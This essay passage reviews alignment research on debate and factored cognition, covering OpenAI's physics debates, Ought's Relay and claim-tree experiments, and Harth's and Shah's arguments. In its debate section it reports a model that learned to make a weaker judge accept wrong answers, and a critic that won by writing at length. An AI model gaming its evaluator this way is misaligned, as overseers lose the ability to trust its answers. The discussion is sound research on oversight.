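The other highlighted item in issue 86 was about debate, and Shah liked it much better. *Writeup* described work that Barnes, Christiano and colleagues did at OpenAI in the second half of 2019. Two people who understood a physics problem argued for different answers, one honestly and one dishonestly, before a judge who didn't understand it. The problems came from the book *Thinking Physics*. One is whether the water level changes when a floating ice cube with an air bubble in it melts. The researchers wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time within ten minutes.

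The first debates were free-form, and they didn't work reliably even with smart judges who spent about an hour on them. Dishonest debaters dodged questions, changed the subject or framed the problem misleadingly. The team then made both sides state short claims at the same time and object to specific parts of each other's arguments. Each later round dealt with one disputed objection, until the disagreement was small enough to judge.

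This exposed a new problem, ambiguity. In Shah's example, a dishonest debater says there are five primes between 0 and 10 (there are four) because there are three between 0 and 5 and two between 5 and 10. Whichever half the opponent attacks, the debater can defend it by counting 5 in that half.

The solution was cross-examination, in which a debater questions an earlier copy of the opponent. The copy doesn't know which half the debater is attacking, so it has to commit to one meaning or risk contradicting itself. Since nobody can copy a person, the team worked out approximations, such as replaying the debate when an answer changes.

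Shah wrote in the Alignment Newsletter that "the problems found were crisp" and that there were good arguments that the solutions worked. Reading the examples made Shah more optimistic about debate in general, "mostly from a felt sense" that the concrete results were getting closer to the theoretical ideal.

Shah gave no accuracy figure for these debates, and Barnes and colleagues wrote that their mechanisms still had many easy-to-find failures. Barnes later told Filan (2021) in an interview that "experiments is a slightly strong word" for this work. Shah was therefore encouraged by the debate work even though it had no score, while he discounted the score from the movie-review experiment.

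There is a reasonable case for that, since a clear explanation of why a method fails can be more useful at this stage than a percentage from 49 trees, and the debate team had tried out its solutions while Ought had only proposed some. One debate rule also dealt with a problem from the movie reviews by letting debaters object to an argument's overall structure in their own words, which Ought's expert needed to do about the Chinese ban. But good arguments that a solution works are weaker evidence than a test in which it does, and Shah's two opinions don't show whether debate or factored evaluation was closer to working.

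By December 2020, a problem that the debate team had already identified but couldn't solve looked more serious. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano reported that a dishonest debater can often build a long argument in which a few steps are wrong and neither side knows which. The opponent can't lead the judge to the flaw, so judging a single path no longer works. Honest arguments can look much the same. Two honest arguments about physics had around 30 claims each with less than half of the argument written out. Judges often needed to be at least 99% confident about a single claim to reach the right verdict, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable to expect.

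By January 2021, when Shah summarized this in issue 132 of the Alignment Newsletter, the optimism had given way to uncertainty. Shah noted that the problem also affects iterated amplification, but was unsure whether it would matter in practice and felt "very confused" about it.

Debate has since done better in training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), a Google DeepMind paper with Shah as the last author, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues trained a model to solve mathematics problems with a weaker model as the judge. Without an opponent, the model learned to make the judge accept wrong answers. With a critic arguing against each solution, the judge stayed reliable for much longer, and the model's best accuracy was about two percentage points higher. The critic had a word limit because in early runs it learned to win by writing at length. But the judge read the whole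 exchange, and nobody split the argument into subclaims, so this success doesn't depend on the step-by-step judging that Ought had tested.

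## What small experiments with people can show about amplification

Mosaic and the claim trees limited what each participant could see. Relay, the other app Ought tried in the autumn of 2018, limited only how long each participant could work. Everyone could see the whole problem and everything earlier participants had written. Relay therefore tested an easier version of the idea, in which people had to finish a long task in short turns but knew what the task was.

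### Ten minutes each on one problem

Buck Shlegeris proposed the game after reading Christiano's posts on amplification, and Ben Goldhaber built the app and ran the experiments. The problems came from Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles that people usually solve by writing a short program. One asks how many ways 100 can be written as a sum of at least two positive integers. Each player worked for ten minutes with a shared document for notes and a code editor, and then the next player took over. The game ended when someone computed the right answer, which the website could confirm.

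Ought reported that 98 users had signed up and made 281 attempts on 40 problems, in about 47 hours of work. They solved four. (A fuller account that Goldhaber and Owain Evans published in July 2020 gives 103 programmers and 48 hours, and the same four solutions.)

The relays solved only four of the 40 problems, but most of the problems got little time. The average problem got seven attempts, or about 70 minutes, and fifteen got fewer than five attempts, or 40 minutes at most. One player working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per problem, and Goldhaber and Evans expected a relay to be substantially slower. The SAT sessions had been at least six times slower than a single reader. At six times the solo time, a relay would have needed two hours for the easiest problems and nine for the hardest.

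Ought gave other reasons for not drawing strong conclusions from the result. Players needed several attempts to learn that the aim was to leave the next person better off, not to get as far as possible themselves. Some couldn't have solved the problems alone either, which makes it hard to blame the failures on splitting up the work. Most players were also strangers, who couldn't be confident that the code they took over was free of bugs.

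In the longest relay, 41 players worked in turn on a problem called Pandigital Step Numbers, for nearly seven hours in total. A mistake in one line of code survived to the last turn, and Goldhaber and Evans thought it had probably contributed to the relay's failure. More players wouldn't necessarily have helped, because each would have had the same ten minutes to understand the program. Testing the parts of the program separately might have helped, and Ought listed such tests among the strategies that seemed useful.

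Some relays went better. Thirteen attempts on another problem produced an answer that was off by only a hundred-millionth. One participant recalled opening ten pages of notes and sometimes spending the whole turn reading. They made the most progress when someone had left a clear next step, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers, which takes no understanding of the rest of the problem. Such steps closely resemble the self-contained subquestions Mosaic required, and players here found them useful without being forced to write them.

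In a comment under the 2020 account, Goldhaber wrote that there wasn't much to conclude about factored cognition. The groups had found the problems hard, but the cause might have been the choice of problems, the teams or the software. That seems right, given how little time most problems got. Goldhaber did offer some design advice, which was to let people hide details that the next person doesn't need and to decide what each part of a task should return before anyone starts on it.

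Relay is not in the title of any *Alignment Newsletter* issue, but each title names only one or two of the issue's main items.

### Harth's doubt about finding the right questions

A more theoretical challenge came a few months later from Harth, who wanted to state the factored cognition hypothesis precisely and concluded that debate and HCH depend on different versions of it. In *Preface to the Sequence on Factored Cognition*, Harth (2020) contrasted Ought's several years of work with the position of "a single person who just finished a master's degree". LessWrong's *Factored Cognition*, an index of posts on the subject, lists the last post in the sequence with the date 24 January 2021.

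Harth defines an explanation of a statement as a list of other statements, plus the claim that together they imply it. Explaining each of those statements produces a tree. An idealized debate works if every question has a tree for the correct answer in which the judge can verify every statement at the bottom. The first debater gives an answer and an explanation, the second chooses which statement to expand, and the judge checks only the statement they end on.

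Harth's example is a proof in linear algebra that a certain kind of operator can't exist. One step is λ² + λ + 1 = (λ + ½)² + ¾. A judge who remembers some school algebra can check this by multiplying out the bracket, without knowing what an operator is.

The people in an HCH tree have to find the steps of a proof themselves, because there are no debaters who already know it. Harth suspected that finding the steps might be most of the work. He compared someone at the top of an HCH tree, who has one hour, with a single person who can think for a hundred years. Both split problems into parts, as anyone who multiplies 12 by 17 in their head probably does by first working out 10 × 17 and 2 × 17. But the person with a hundred years can alternate between asking and answering millions of times, and each answer can suggest a better question. For example, a chess player who has studied several lines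 of play may notice that one enemy bishop spoils most of them, and only then know to ask how to deal with it.

Harth used a simple model of this in which each answer increases a person's understanding by a fixed fraction *c*, so *t* answers multiply it by (1 + *c*)ᵗ. For illustration, suppose each answer from a subtree adds 10% and the person with one hour has time for 30 of them. Their understanding grows about 17-fold and stops. The other person might gain only 0.01% per question, but would pass the same point after about 28,600 questions and could keep going. The person with one hour couldn't answer a question that requires more than 17-fold growth, even if every subtree answered perfectly. Everyone else in the tree has the same hour, so adding more levels doesn't help.

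One possible solution is to ask a subtree which question to ask next. Harth thought this would be roughly as hard as solving the original problem, because good questions depend on what the person asking has already worked out. All of that would have to go into the text of the question, and intuitions that take many examples to acquire are hard to put into text. Stuhlmüller had admitted much the same difficulty in 2018 with the textbook example.

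Harth then predicted, with 85% confidence, that Ought would not manage to show a group doing something like the hardest exercise in a textbook if each person was new to the material and had at most 30 minutes. Before writing the sequence, Harth's confidence had been 50–60%. Harth was more optimistic about debate, where the debaters can supply a good decomposition and the judge only has to follow it.

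### Shah's argument from very large trees

Shah replied in a comment with a draft summary and opinion for the newsletter, and revised the summary when Harth asked for changes. One revision made clear that the judge must be able to verify the final statement confidently, not just think it 80% likely.

Shah agreed with most of the sequence but not with its exclusion of brute force, which means trying every possible way of splitting a question. Harth had left this out because a decomposition is supposed to make a problem simpler. Shah thought brute force becomes much more feasible in a tree of the size amplification is meant to approximate, perhaps 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) people. Even with only a billion people, he didn't expect the reasoning to look anything like one person's.

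Shah noted that a binary tree with 2¹⁰⁰ − 1 nodes has a depth of only 99. Each round of amplification and distillation adds one level, so 99 rounds would be enough if distillation were perfect. He guessed that imperfect distillation might multiply this by 100, to 9,900 rounds, which he still considered reasonable.

This is a good reply to Harth's model, which assumes that someone in the tree has to understand the question. People who carry out an algorithm only have to get their own steps right, as in Ought's lambda calculus evaluator. But somebody still has to choose the algorithm, and brute force works only if the people in the tree can recognize a good decomposition. A search that tries a billion bad decompositions and wrongly approves one in a million will approve a thousand of them. Dai raised the same worry about reinforcement learning in 2019, arguing that a wide enough search finds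 the flaws in the evaluator. So brute force may solve Harth's problem, but it needs very reliable evaluation, and Ought's judges were far from that reliable.

Harth asked whether amplification could then work even if nobody could ever demonstrate the textbook result with human participants, and Shah said yes. He didn't expect a small number of people to solve hard textbook exercises "without any additional tricks", and didn't think Ought had expected it either. From early on, Ought had talked about reaching larger trees by automating some of the splitting or by storing and reusing strategies.

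Ought's 2018 update supports Shah's memory of this. It described a prototype called Affable that recorded what people did and turned it into code that could run again without them. Ought also expected later experiments to rely increasingly on automation alongside human work.

Shah added that Ought had tended to try experiments whose success would support a case for safety, rather than ones whose failure would refute factored cognition. That would explain why Ought talked about tasks as hard as the last exercise in a textbook.

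### Success and failure at a small scale

The experiments were small compared with the depth of 99 that Shah was talking about. The tree that ran for more than two months in 2019 took 195 assignments, enough to fill a binary tree to between depth 6 and depth 7.

A group that small would probably fail at a hard textbook exercise whether or not the hypothesis is true, so a failure is weak evidence against it. Suppose the chance of failure is 95% if the hypothesis is true and 99% if it's false. Someone who initially gave the hypothesis a 50% chance should drop only to 49% after seeing a failure, but should rise to 83% after seeing a success. With numbers like these, it makes sense to attempt the hard task, as long as everyone accepts that the group will probably fail and that they will learn almost nothing from it.

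The argument also limits what Ought could have learned from success on easier tasks. If a tree of 10³⁰ people would reason in ways that no individual does, then a group that answers an SAT question through ordinary reading hasn't tested that kind of reasoning, and neither have judges who correctly evaluate a four-step argument about a film. An optimist who dismisses failed experiments as too small can't count successful experiments of the same size as evidence for amplification.

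Shah's comments on the earlier experiments were mostly consistent with this, since he hadn't drawn strong conclusions from any of them. But in 2020 he had mainly blamed the low accuracy on movie reviews being an unclear subject. Repeating the experiment with a clearer subject would test that explanation. The argument from scale would apply to a poor result on any subject, so relying on it makes it harder to find out if the hypothesis is wrong.

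It also depends on errors not building up from round to round. Shah's factor of 100 allows for slower progress, but more rounds help only if they don't add mistakes faster than they remove them. If each round had a 1% chance of introducing a lasting mistake, 99 rounds would avoid one about 37% of the time, and 9,900 rounds almost never would. A huge tree could include the same question many times so that the answers can be compared, but the helpers are copies of one model, so they will tend to make the same mistakes. Even Relay's 41 players, who were all different people, passed the same wrong line of code along to the end.

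Small experiments are better suited to studying these errors than to solving hard problems. They can measure how often people get a step wrong, whether smaller steps reduce the error rate, and how often someone further up the tree notices a mistake. If people kept making serious mistakes however small the steps became, that would be a problem for trees of any size. The experiments with claim trees of depth 1 and depth 2 began to study these errors.

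### From human participants to language models

Ought doesn't seem to have taken such measurements further. The movie-review report is the last post about experiments of this kind listed in Ought's *Updates*. Evans (2020) announced the report on LessWrong in *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments*. Around 2023, Dai asked in a comment there whether it was the final update. The results didn't seem very conclusive to Dai, and Ought had talked about further experiments. Dai wanted to know what had happened and what it implied for alignment schemes that rely on factored cognition. Nobody had replied by September 2025.

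After the experiments with people, Ought raised $3.8 million in donations, took up judgmental forecasting (estimating the chances of future events) and then built Elicit, an AI research assistant that finds academic papers and summarizes their findings. Elicit later became an independent company with $9 million in venture funding. Ought argued that few things help AI safety more than building products and trying out ideas. That is a reason to build Elicit, but Dai can't tell from it whether the experiments had gone badly. Cost and the disagreement among the judges are both plausible reasons for stopping them.

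Ought kept working on factored cognition. In 2022 it argued for supervising the process a machine learning system uses to reach its answers, as well as the outcomes. That September it released a software library, the Interactive Composition Explorer, with a tutorial on factored cognition with language models. Models can fill far more workspaces than Ought could have staffed with people, which removes one of the main obstacles to larger trees.

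The wider dispute continued on 5 August 2022, when John Wentworth posted *Rant on Problem Factorization for Alignment*, which drew 53 comments. Logan Zoellner took the opposite side the next day, possibly in reply, with *A Deceptively Simple Argument in favor of Problem Factorization*. LessWrong also lists a more recent post, Aaron Sandoval's *Factored Cognition Strengthens Monitoring and Thwarts Attacks*, from June 2025. Catching an AI system that misbehaves is a more modest goal than matching a tree of 10³⁰ people, and researchers can test it at a far smaller scale.

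Shah, now at Google DeepMind, still worries about evaluation. In *rohinmshah's shortform*, a thread of short posts, Shah compares using AI for alignment research to hiring people. More competent help usually means better work, but Shah says it would be very misleading to call hiring people a safety plan. One risk is that a hire's work looks good only because the employer is bad at evaluating it, and Shah considers such risks more severe with AI. Ought turned to factored evaluation in 2019 because of the same problem.
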